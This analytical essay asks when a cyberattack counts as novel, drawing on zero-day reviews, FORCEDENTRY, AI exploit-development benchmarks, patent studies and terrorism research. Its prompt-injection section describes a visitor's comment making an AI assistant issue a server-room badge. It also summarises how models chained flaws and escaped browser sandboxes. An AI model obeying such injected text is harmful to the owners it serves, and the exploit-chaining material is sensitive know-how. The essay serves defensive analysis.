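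In 2021 defenders detected and disclosed 58 zero-days. Stone, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, found that 39 of them were memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Seventeen of these were "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. Only two of the 58 stood out to her as novel. She could compare the year's 14 Chrome zero-days with previous exploits and public research, and every component they targeted had appeared there before. Apple's browser engine and Android had hardly any earlier recorded attacks, so she relied more on flaws that researchers had published for those.

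Many zero-days resemble an earlier flaw much more closely than a shared type would require. Stone, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, showed that 6 of the 24 detected that year were close relatives of flaws already disclosed, and set out the code side by side. Google's analysts attributed four Internet Explorer zero-days, spread over about two years, to the same group, which used one type of flaw and one exploitation method throughout. Some of the year's exploits needed a change of only a line or two. (Stone doubts that anybody really used one of the six, a flaw in Firefox, but kept it because the official advisory listed it as exploited.)

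The proportion was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days by 15 June, at least nine of them variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In some cases the vendor had blocked the path that the example exploit took but left the underlying mistake in place. In others a later change undid the repair. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days for the whole year. It suggests several reasons for the rise, including that defenders had become better at recognising variants, so the rise doesn't show that attackers had become less inventive.

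The other 24 zero-days of 2022 do not count as new mechanisms just because they were not variants. A variant is a close relative of one particular flaw, and a zero-day without such a relative can still be an ordinary use-after-free. Under the test, an ordinary use-after-free has nothing new at the level of CWE, whether or not it is a variant. At the level of CVE, variants and non-variants are both new, but a variant differs only slightly from the earlier flaw, for example by reaching the same mistake through a second path.

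The latest comparable review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, covers 90 zero-days tracked in 2025. Roughly 35% were memory-safety flaws, compared with the 67% that were memory corruption in 2021, but other old types of flaw made up much of the rest. Database injection, command injection and missing checks on who is allowed to do what were common in equipment that businesses connect to the internet. Nearly half of the 90 were in products for businesses, so the targets also differed between the two years.

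Charrier and colleagues describe the year's flaws as "known, yet prolific, problems", which fits the older pattern. But they don't count variants or novel cases, and they report that commercial spyware vendors found new techniques for bypassing recently added security boundaries. The pattern appears to hold for types of flaw, but the review gives no figure for exploitation methods. Google has also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The use of AI doesn't show whether the flaw involves a new mechanism, so the test would still have to be applied to it.

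### FORCEDENTRY and the layers of a step

The two zero-days that impressed Stone in 2021 came from a single operation. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that investigates spyware, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found an exploit that infected iPhones through the iMessage app without the owner touching anything. It named the exploit FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware.

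Beer and Groß (2022) of Project Zero describe how the attack started with a PDF disguised as an animated image. The phone's software passed part of the file to a decoder for JBIG2, an image-compression format. The decoder had an integer overflow, meaning a calculation produced a number too large for the space set aside for it, which let the program write outside its proper memory. Programmers have known about this type of mistake for decades, so a test that looked only at the flaw would find nothing new.

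The exploitation method was much stranger. An attacker who can corrupt memory usually still has to locate data and do some arithmetic, which is easier with a script. The JBIG2 format has no scripting language, but it does have logical operations for combining parts of an image. The attackers used these to build NAND gates, the simple circuits from which any digital computer can be built. They assembled registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator with more than 70,000 drawing commands, and ran the next stage of the attack on this improvised machine. Beer and Groß ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen.

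Whether a mechanism counts as new depends on how narrowly it is described. Before FORCEDENTRY, attackers had long made programs compute with their own parts, as in return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of code that the victim's program already contains. FORCEDENTRY is therefore familiar if described as "computing with the victim's own operations", but new if described as "building a computer from the drawing commands of an image format". The narrower description seems better for planning defences, since a defence that restricts jumps between fragments of code would not stop drawing commands that the decoder carries out as designed.

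A novelty profile should therefore record the flaw and the exploitation method separately. This is useful in practice because a defender who had removed the integer overflow would have stopped the attack without anticipating the use of NAND gates.

The second zero-day let the attackers escape the sandbox, the compartment that is supposed to contain a compromised program. It exploited only logic errors, without memory corruption. Stone calls it one of the few such escapes detected in real attacks, which implies that there had been others. She therefore uses "novel" for exploits that surprised an expert reviewer, and a strict application of the test might not count this one.

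### What the record leaves out

These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, which is the most serious objection to drawing conclusions from them. If defenders look for familiar patterns, most of the attacks they find will be familiar. Stone raises this possibility herself and says she would have expected at least a few more surprises among the 58.

The record shows clear signs of gaps. As of her review of 2021, it contained no zero-day attack on a processor flaw, so any zero-day use of something like Spectre had not been publicly caught. It contained only two attacks on messaging apps since 2014, although attackers obviously want to get into those. FORCEDENTRY had been in use since at least February 2021 when Apple patched it on 13 September, after Citizen Lab examined one activist's phone. Such attacks need no click, last only a short time and often leave nothing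 for the victim to notice. Only 5 of the 58 came with a public sample of the exploit, so for most of them the reviewers could judge the flaw but not the exploitation method, which was the new part of FORCEDENTRY.

A small calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that defenders are r times as likely to detect a zero-day of a familiar kind as one with a new mechanism. Taking Stone's two cases at face value, the true ratio of new to familiar is

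new / familiar = r × 2/56.

About 3% of zero-days are new if r is 1, about 26% if r is 10, and half if r is 28. Nobody knows r, and even the 3% figure is uncertain because the two cases came from one operation. Google's later review also counts 69 zero-days for 2021 instead of 58, so Stone's comparison leaves out eleven.

There is some evidence against a very large r. The number of detected zero-days more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, which Stone attributes largely to more people looking and more vendors disclosing what they found. That wider search did not find many new mechanisms. Google also reports that attackers and researchers increasingly find the same flaws independently, which would be surprising if attackers mostly worked on things researchers had never thought of. Neither point is decisive, because a wider search with the same methods may miss the same things, and people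 can only notice an overlap when researchers have found the flaw too.

So the counts are poor evidence that new mechanisms are rare, but they do provide good support for the weaker claim that attackers often succeed without them, since the 56 familiar attacks happened however many others went undetected. The weaker claim is still useful to a defender, because better patching would have prevented many of the 56.

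Recorded attacks are weaker evidence of what attackers could do if they had to. Stone wants defences good enough to force attackers to find new types of flaw in new places and exploit them by new methods, and she treats their reliance on old techniques as a sign that the industry's defences aren't yet that good. If she is right, recorded attacks are familiar partly because defences are weak, and new mechanisms might become more common as defences improve. Every number in the reviews is compatible with the view that capable attackers will invent something unforeseen.

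### Prompt injection

Suppose the office manager adds an AI assistant to the visitor-registration page. It reads what visitors type, summarises it for reception and issues badges. A visitor writes in the comments box that the assistant should issue a badge for the server room, and it does. This is *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to process. Another example is the calendar invitation with hidden instructions that Iyer and colleagues added to their catalogue.

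Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the case for calling its mechanism old is that both attacks exploit a system that receives its owner's instructions together with a stranger's text and fails to keep them apart. At that level of detail, an entry that reads "confuses data with instructions" fully explains why each attack works.

The case for calling prompt injection new rests on how developers can defend against it. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database won't run the text as a command. Current language models have no equivalent that comes with a guarantee. Developers can label the visitor's text as untrusted and train the model to disregard any instructions in it, but the model learned from examples how to react to such labels, and an unusual wording may get through. SQL injection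 works because the programmer neglected to use a boundary the database has, so a reader couldn't learn from its entry that language models have no strict boundary.

On a third view, the fact comes from a different entry, the forged memo. Clerks have always been liable to act on forged memos, so a manager who has planned for them already knows that a reader of instructions may obey the wrong person. Prompt injection would then use an old mechanism against a new kind of target.

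Checking which response the manager plans narrows the disagreement over whether prompt injection was a new mechanism. If the manager plans to separate text from commands, prompt injection needs its own entry, and its mechanism was new relative to any catalogue that went no further than SQL injection. If the manager plans to stop anything that reads strangers' text from issuing badges, one entry covers the database, the clerk and the assistant, and the mechanism was old. The second response is available today and works whether or not the model detects the attack, but it makes the assistant less useful to reception. In 2026 the question matters mainly for classifying the early cases, because a defender who already lists prompt injection can no longer call its mechanism new.

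## Testing for a new combination

An attack that uses only known mechanisms can still be new in the way its steps fit together. The obvious test is to compare its sequence of steps with the sequences already on record, but there are too many possible sequences for this to work. If a catalogue lists 200 techniques, the number of ordered chains of five different ones is

200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 = 304,278,004,800,

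or about 300 billion. A defender who had recorded a million different chains of this length would have covered about one in 300,000. Ignoring the order of the steps still leaves about 2.5 billion sets of five. Almost any campaign described in this much detail is therefore a new sequence, and if that were enough to make it a novel combination, the label would apply to nearly everything.

The calculation counts all the chains an attacker could choose, but many of the 300 billion make no sense, because a step has to supply something that the next one needs. Attackers also don't choose at random, and tend to repeat what has worked. But even a trivial variation, such as swapping two steps that could go in either order, produces a sequence that nobody has recorded, though it gives the defender nothing new to prepare for.

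### Two conditions

A more useful test is to ask why the owner tolerated each step. An attack made of listed mechanisms is a new combination if it meets two conditions.

1. The joined steps achieve something that none of them achieves alone.
2. The owner tolerated each step because they assumed that the other steps would be absent.

To check the second condition, the analyst writes down why the owner could tolerate each step, then checks whether the other steps make that reason false. In the fire-alarm attack, the manager tolerated false alarms partly because the guard checks whoever comes back in, and thought one guard was enough because people normally arrive a few at a time. Both reasons are false when a crowd returns after the alarm.

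An intruder who tailgates through the front door and then opens an inner office with a copied badge also gets further than either method alone would take them. But the manager didn't assume that nobody would tailgate when deciding how to handle copied badges, and cancelling the badge works just as well against someone already inside. This intruder has carried out two listed attacks in a row, and the planned responses cover both.

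Owners seldom write down why they tolerated a step. An analyst can sometimes find the reason in severity ratings, design notes, or a decision to leave a flaw unfixed. Otherwise the analyst has to reconstruct it and should label it as a reconstruction, because a plausible reason is easy to think of once the attack has shown which assumption was wrong. If nobody had considered the step, the owner had no reason to tolerate it, and the attack may belong under new mechanisms or new targets instead.

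### Within one field and across fields

Some combinations draw on one specialist's knowledge, while others join things that people normally learn in separate trades. The usual examples of the second kind are Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the September 11 attacks. Only cross-field combinations bear directly on the dispute about cross-domain general intelligence, because a narrow tool could cover everything needed to find a combination within one field, even if it is very hard to find.

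The boundary between fields is partly a matter of convention. A reasonable rule is to name a trade and treat everything a competent practitioner is expected to know as one field. The fire-alarm attack is within-field by this rule, because anyone who manages a building deals with both alarms and doors. A consultant who knew only about fire drills would need cross-domain ability to think of it, but the attack would still be within-field, because the classification depends on the knowledge the combination draws on, not on how a particular attacker thought of it.

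A cross-field combination can also come from a team rather than one person. *Inventing modern invention* (2024), a study of innovation in the United States, argues that industrial research laboratories made high-skill teamwork possible outside the family, and links this to a large increase in novelty. A group of attackers can similarly recruit a person from each field, but someone still has to see that the fields are worth combining.

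### The OpenBSD flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes flaws that Anthropic's new language model found in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw, now patched, let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that most internet programs use to exchange data reliably.

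TCP numbers the data it sends so the receiving machine can report what has arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported reports that acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sending machine keeps a list of the gaps. With each new report, it deletes any gaps that have been filled and adds one to the end of the list if more data is missing. The flaw in this code had three parts.

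| Part of the flaw | Why it did no harm alone | How another part changed that |
|---|---|---|
| The code checked the end of an acknowledged range but not the start | Acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10 | A start that was far enough out of range made the comparisons below go wrong |
| If one report deleted the only gap and also added a new one, the code wrote to an invalid address | The start of the range would have to be both low enough to delete the gap and high enough to add one | The faulty comparisons made both appear true |
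| The code compared positions *a* and *b* by the sign of *a* − *b* in 32-bit arithmetic, which overflows if they are about 2³¹ apart | Genuine positions are never that far apart | The missing check let an attacker supply one that was |

No part could crash a machine without the others, so the flaw meets the condition of joint effect. It also fits the tolerance condition unusually well, because each reason in the middle column depends on the absence of something in another row. However, "tolerated" may be too strong a word. Carlini and colleagues explain why the code normally worked, but they do not claim that OpenBSD's developers had noticed the three parts and accepted them. The reasons are therefore reconstructions, and it is safest to say only that the code depended on them.

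Whether this counts as a combination also depends on the level of detail. It is a single flaw when classified by CVE, but by CWE it combines three familiar types of mistake: a missing check, an integer overflow and a write through an invalid pointer. The combination is new only relative to this program's assumptions. All three parts also belong to one field, since anyone who reviews networking code professionally would know them.

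Carlini and colleagues found the flaw by running the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. They asked the model to look for a vulnerability and gave each run a different file to focus on, so that it wouldn't keep finding the same flaw. The successful run cost less than $50, but, as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The case is good evidence that a model can find a within-field combination that earlier reviewers overlooked, at least when someone pays for a wide search.

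An owner's reason for accepting a weakness can also stop being valid. Carlini and colleagues describe a mistake introduced in 2003 in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. The mistake was harmless until 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it and turned it into a vulnerability.

The example from FreeBSD, another operating system, looks more like a combination but fails the test. The attack takes over a file server in six messages, using identifying details that the server gives to anyone who asks. Giving out those details was tolerable as long as nobody could do much with them. But the central flaw lets a stranger overwrite part of the system's memory, which the owner would not have tolerated whatever they assumed about the other steps. The many steps make the attack laborious to build, but patching that one flaw stops it.

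### Chains of vulnerabilities

Attackers often need several flaws because defenders have added layers of protection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Linux, which places its core code and data at a random location in memory each time it starts. An attacker with a flaw that lets them write to memory therefore doesn't know what they would overwrite. A second flaw that lets them read memory can reveal the location, and the two together can give them full control. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take control of a Linux machine on which it already had an ordinary user's access. Several thousand scans also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the layered defences kept the model from exploiting any of them.

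The most elaborate example is a web browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities. It got through both the sandbox in which the browser runs code from web pages and the further barrier that the operating system adds around it. The vulnerabilities were unpatched when Carlini and colleagues described the exploit, so they withheld the technical details and published cryptographic fingerprints of the browser exploits so that they could later show they had the exploits. It is unclear how much of the work people did. Carlini and colleagues list an escape from a browser's sandbox among the exploits that the model wrote autonomously, but they also describe working with the model to extend a browser exploit in a very similar way.

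Whether the browser chain counts as a new combination depends on what the defender had planned for. Browser makers built sandboxes because they expected attackers to sometimes take over the code inside them, so they had already anticipated a takeover followed by an escape. FORCEDENTRY, the 2021 iPhone exploit, followed the same sequence. At that level, only the individual flaws in the chain are new. At a finer level, the combination would be new if somebody had left one of the four flaws unfixed because the others seemed unlikely.

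There is some evidence that owners do this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed reports from companies that had used the model on their own software. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both said that it could chain low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits, and that this helped them decide which low-severity flaws to fix. A low rating is close to a written record that the owner tolerates a flaw, since engineers take it to mean that the fix can wait. These reports are brief and come from Anthropic's partners, but they fit the second condition better than the more dramatic browser exploit does. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model had not found entirely new classes of flaw, which also suggests that the novelty was in how it combined them.

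Carlini and colleagues think models may weaken defences that make exploitation tedious but not impossible. This affects how an analyst should read the second condition. An owner may know which other flaws would make a flaw dangerous and still leave it unfixed, because they think few people would spend weeks combining them. In that case, the owner foresaw the combination but misjudged how much work it would take.

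### Measuring how well models join the pieces

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on three benchmarks. It distinguishes turning a flaw into an *exploit primitive*, a reusable ability such as reading any chosen location in memory, from combining primitives into a complete attack.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows this process in the most detail. It covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model got a vulnerable version of the engine, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool, and the engine's normal defences stayed on. An automatic grader checked for 16 abilities, in five tiers. To get credit for reading memory, for example, an exploit had to return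 a random number that the grader had just hidden, and do so in three rounds with the memory arranged differently each time.

Each model made three attempts at every flaw. The table gives the number of flaws on which at least one attempt reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
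| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Built primitives inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Built primitives that work outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second version of the test, the software reminded models to keep going or to wrap up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws in this version, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 successes in at least one of the two versions. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's coding software.

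All four models built primitives outside the sandbox for far fewer flaws than they did inside it. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview shows no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it had already got out, 18 of which it went on to finish. On 14 others, it built primitives inside the sandbox but never left. So the hard part seems to have been getting the piece that connects the inside to the outside, and assembling the rest was comparatively routine.

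The known exploits for a flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Nobody had published the plan, so it was new to the public record, although two specialists had already thought of it.

The benchmark as a whole provides little evidence about whether models invent combinations. Its tiers describe the usual route from a flaw to control of the program, which human experts worked out long ago. The model also starts with a flaw that someone else found. A model with a high score can carry out a known kind of chain on a new flaw, which matters to defenders whether or not the chain is new.

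The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into unauthorised control, which it proves by retrieving a protected code. Another model then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. With the standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. They retrieved the code in another 69 and 90 cases, respectively, by using a different flaw, often one close to the intended one.

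Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These drops roughly show how much defenders gain by making an attacker supply several pieces instead of one. The agents that still succeeded partly used known methods, including published techniques for escaping V8's sandbox. As in ExploitBench, the pieces and the general plan were familiar.

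The comparison between models is slightly less even than it appears. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview on both benchmarks, although Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts. Cheng and colleagues state that all models in ExploitGym had identical prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. These details could affect the exact totals but are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 157 for Mythos Preview against 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

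For the third benchmark, SCONE-bench, Anthropic used 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a total of $35 million. The score is the amount stolen, so it doesn't show whether an exploit combined several flaws or used only one.

The results from May no longer show what the best models can do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI Astra Brings Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation to AI*, OpenAI also tested Astra on V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, to avoid any it might have seen in training, and Astra found two unknown vulnerabilities while building a chain. If so, Astra supplied missing pieces itself instead of only arranging the ones provided. OpenAI reported both results itself, and both concern a single field.

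### How often inventors recombine

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Its results give a rough idea of how often new things come from new components and how often from new arrangements. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, chosen from about 161,000. If an earlier patent has exactly the same set of codes, such as {A, B}, the later patent reuses a combination. Otherwise, its combination is new.

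Seventy-seven percent of the patents had at least two codes. The share with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one, and this ratio stayed about the same for almost two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing.

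The 40% repeat rate is surprisingly high, because inventors who chose combinations at random would hardly ever repeat one. They evidently return to arrangements that work, and attackers probably do too. But even if attackers repeated themselves as often as inventors, a test based on sequence alone would still classify about six in ten campaigns as new, too many for the test to be useful.

In *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, Strumsky and Lobo (2015) used the same codes to divide patents among four sources of novelty, ranging from creating a capability with few antecedents, through combining capabilities, to refining existing ones. They found that inventors have mostly combined capabilities and rarely created original ones. An earlier working paper by Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky also gives original technologies "a very limited role". Both papers add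 that reuse has recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new inventions. This is hard to reconcile with the steady 60% that Youn and colleagues report, unless they draw the line between reuse and recombination differently. Youn and colleagues count adding one code to an old set as a new combination, whereas a stricter definition would count many of those patents as refinements.

Youn and colleagues also measured something close to the distinction between within-field and cross-field combinations. They call a patent with several codes *narrow* if all its codes belong to the same technology class, and *broad* otherwise. About half of such patents were narrow before 1930, about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and about half again by the end of the period. Broad combinations are therefore common, but there are 474 classes, so many broad patents probably join technologies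 that one engineer would know. An important patent can also stay mostly within one class. For example, 20 of the 24 codes on the patent for recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering practical, come from a single class.

The rarity of new components matches the record of detected zero-days, but the percentages are a poor guide to attacks, for several reasons.

- A patent has to be new, non-obvious and useful before the office grants it, so the figures describe inventions that have already passed a test of novelty. An attack has to pass no such test, and an attacker may prefer an old one that works.
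- Each patent covers one invention made of closely related parts. The Wright brothers' patent of 1906 covers a method of controlling a flying machine, not the aeroplane. A campaign with many steps is more like the aeroplane.
- Examiners record only the technologies responsible for an invention's novelty, whereas the record of an attack includes every step, however ordinary.
- When the office adds a code, it goes back and relabels all the earlier patents that used the technology. This makes components appear older than they seemed at the time, which is the kind of hindsight that a dated catalogue is meant to prevent.
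- Inventors publish their work in return for legal protection, while attackers usually try to keep theirs secret.

Patent data also have no equivalent of the second condition, because no defender has decided what to tolerate. Youn and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure the quality of inventions. So a new combination of codes corresponds at most to a new sequence of steps, and the share of attacks that would pass the full test could be much smaller than 60%.

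An older study of manufacturers is more useful for understanding why defenders overlook combinations. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) used the term *architectural innovation* for a change in how a product's components fit together that leaves the components themselves largely the same. Among companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers, they found that established firms repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines rearranged familiar parts. They argued that a firm organises its teams and habits of communication around the components of its current product, so its engineers know each part well but stop examining how the parts affect one another.

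Defenders often divide their work in a similar way. If a fire-safety contractor trains the marshals and a security firm employs the guard, each can do its job correctly without knowing that it relies on the other. The contractor could then send the marshals home earlier to save money, and nobody at the security firm would hear about it. A manager could track this dependence by recording each weakness they tolerate alongside the other defence they are counting on, and rereading the entry whenever that defence changes.

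## Testing for a new target

An attack can use only steps the owner has listed, in a listed order, and still succeed because its target isn't on the list. When someone used a copied badge to turn off the office building's air, the manager had planned for the copied badge but not for an attack on the air system. To test for a new target, an analyst holds the method fixed and asks whether the owner had listed the asset, victim or system as attackable.

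1. Describe the method without naming the target. "Hold a copied badge to a reader" describes the ventilation attack and an ordinary break-in equally well.
2. Check that the owner had planned for this method somewhere. If not, the test for a new mechanism comes first.
3. Ask whether somebody who followed the plan to the letter, as it stood before the attack, would have applied it to this target. If the plan doesn't extend to the target, the target is new.

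The manager's plan was for staff to check badges at doors, so even the most careful guard would have ignored the ventilation panel. By this test, the hospital with poor security is not a new target, because its plan covers its wards and computers.

An asset may be missing from the list because nobody expected an attacker to want it, because attacking it was not worthwhile, or because it did not exist at the last revision. The analyst should record which reason applies, since the owner has to correct a different mistake in each case.

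### Targets nobody expected an attacker to want

The ventilation panel is one example, but the best evidence comes from research on terrorism, where the choice of victim is often the main decision. Dolnik (2006), in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, surveyed about fifty years of terrorist methods and then compared four groups in detail. He found that innovation had been mostly incremental, with groups getting better at using existing tactics and technology. He considered very few incidents creative. He expects most groups under pressure from the police, rivals or a failing strategy to modify their methods, attack more kinds of target or attack more intensely. When a government protects one target, he expects most groups to pick another. The exceptions tend to be groups with an emotional attachment to a weapon or to innovation itself.

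The decline of hijacking in the 1970s shows how terrorists can change targets. In 1972 the United States ordered metal detectors for all its airports and agreed with Cuba to return certain hijackers. American hijacking attempts fell from 31 to three within a year. Dolnik rejects the common account that terrorists responded by bombing aircraft in flight instead, because the groups that bombed the most airliners had never hijacked one, and the most active hijackers, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), never turned to midair bombs. But he accepts statistical evidence that other kinds of hostage-taking rose as hijackings fell. Some groups still seized hostages to bargain with, but did so in different places.

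The political scientist Martha Crenshaw discusses the same effect in a paper for a 2010 workshop sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. She and Dolnik rely partly on the same statistical study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. She also gives a counterexample. When Britain introduced measures against car bombs in the early 1970s, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) became more careful but did not shift targets.

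Crenshaw divides terrorist innovation into three types. Strategic innovation means adopting a new goal and a new way of pursuing it. Tactical innovation means changing methods, weapons or targets within an existing strategy, and is much more common. Organisational innovation means changing how a group is structured or recruits. Kfir (2020), in *Counterterrorism and Terrorist Innovation*, notes that she concedes strategic and tactical innovation can be hard to tell apart. Lubrano (2023), in *Navigating Terrorist Innovation*, has since proposed tactical, operational and strategic categories instead. A larger problem for classifying attacks is that "tactical" includes both new methods and new targets, which a novelty profile has to record separately.

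Crenshaw's examples of tactical innovation include several first-time targets. In 1948 the Zionist underground group LEHI assassinated Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine, the first time a group had targeted an international negotiator. The Palestinian group Black September attacked the Munich Olympics in 1972, and the IRA later bombed London's financial districts. Assassination, hostage-taking and bombing were all old methods. But defenders may already have listed a target that no one has attacked before, and whether a target counts as a first depends on how it is described. London's financial districts, for example, were not the first financial target. Crenshaw mentions that a Macedonian group tried to bomb the Ottoman Bank in Constantinople in 1899, hoping to draw the attention of Britain and France, whose investors owned it.

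The workshop studied seven cases in depth: the PFLP's hijackings of 1968 to 1970, the killing of the Spanish prime minister Luis Carrero Blanco in 1973, the IRA's attempt on Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the Tokyo sarin attack and the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the September 11 attacks, and the London bombings of 2005. The organisers chose these cases as examples of innovation, yet the target test gives mixed results even for them. In *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, Rasmussen and Hafez (2010) report a consensus that innovation usually comes from gradually combining earlier innovations.

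One specialist on the PFLP described civil aviation as relatively free of political hijackings before 1968. But American officials had put armed agents on some flights in 1961, after a wave of hijackings by homesick Cubans. To those officials, the airliner was a familiar target and only the purpose was new, since the PFLP wanted the world's attention rather than a flight home. Carrero Blanco was a new kind of victim for the Basque separatist group ETA, which had mostly attacked police and symbolic targets. But he had received an intelligence report that hinted at an attack on him, so he was hardly an unexpected target for the Spanish state. The IRA had tried to kill British prime ministers before 1984.

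Crenshaw argued at the workshop that innovation is less rare than most specialists think, because specialists leave out gradual adaptation and changes of target. Dolnik also counts gradual improvement as innovation, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as innovation. Neither measures how often attackers hit a target that was missing from a defender's list. Their work does suggest that defenders could extend the list by asking what an attacker gains from each protected asset and where else the attacker could get it.

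### Targets that did not pay

Some owners leave an asset off the list because they think nobody would bother to attack it, and they may be right until attacks become cheaper. Suppose a small architects' office in the building uses a drafting program that only two other firms have. A criminal could expect to make $2,000 from breaking into each firm. Finding a flaw in the program and writing an exploit takes $15,000 worth of a specialist's time, or $5,000 per victim. If an AI system can do the same work for $150, the cost falls to $50 per victim.

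| Program | Firms using it | Cost of the exploit | Cost per victim | Profit per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program | 3,000 | $15,000 | $5 | $1,995 |
| Drafting program | 3 | $15,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| Drafting program, with AI | 3 | $150 | $50 | $1,950 |

The architects were safe at $5,000 and are exposed at $50, although nothing about their office has changed. More generally, an attack pays when

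pV > F/N + m,

where V is what a success is worth to the attacker, p is the chance of success, F is the one-off cost of preparing the attack, N is the number of victims who share that cost, and m is the cost of each attempt. The table assumes that every attempt succeeds and costs nothing extra. At a total of $50 per victim, though, the attacker would still make money if slightly more than one attempt in forty succeeded.

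V can be far smaller than the victim's loss. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, caused more than $4 billion in losses in 2017, but victims sent about $250,000 to the payment address. Murphy and Stone (2025) give these figures in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, in discussing what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. The paper also cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year.

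Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce, their time is expensive and some fear prosecution. They expect AI to weaken all three limits by doing the work itself, coaching beginners and removing the habits and reused tools that help investigators identify a culprit. They base this argument on attackers' incentives and don't measure attacks. They also infer from the poor defences that managers don't expect an attack or don't expect it to cost much, but managers may instead know the risk and fail to act.

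Their example of Equifax, the credit agency that lost the records of about 148 million Americans in 2017, shows the difference. An audit had found eight deficiencies in how the company managed updates, and the government had warned it about the flaw the attackers used. Equifax was a known target that had neglected its plan, whereas the architects, who had never thought of themselves as worth attacking, would be a new target.

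Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developing an exploit takes roughly the same work however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on widely used systems. They argue that AI agents make attacks viable against the "long tail" of niche or barely maintained systems that were too much trouble before. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to run an extortion attack for about $0.70 at the prices of the time, and predicts that smaller victims will become profitable. The $0.70 covers only the use of the model. A criminal also has to collect and launder the ransom, and these costs may not fall as quickly.

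In November 2026 Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to look for flaws in a plugin for WordPress, the website software. He recounts in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026) that within six hours he had found, tested and reported a cross-site request forgery flaw. This old type of flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A third party confirmed the flaw within a day, and it received a CVE entry.

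The case is good evidence that F has fallen for some familiar flaws, though one success is little evidence of how often beginners fail. It is weaker evidence about neglected targets, because the plugin is popular enough that it could have been worth attacking without AI. More than 40,000 sites use it, so even a $15,000 exploit would have cost less than 40 cents per site, before the cost of tricking each administrator. Otto had also avoided abandoned software with a handful of users, because he thought nobody would care about a flaw there. Criminals may similarly ignore some neglected targets, because they would earn nothing from attacking a worthless system, however cheap the attack.

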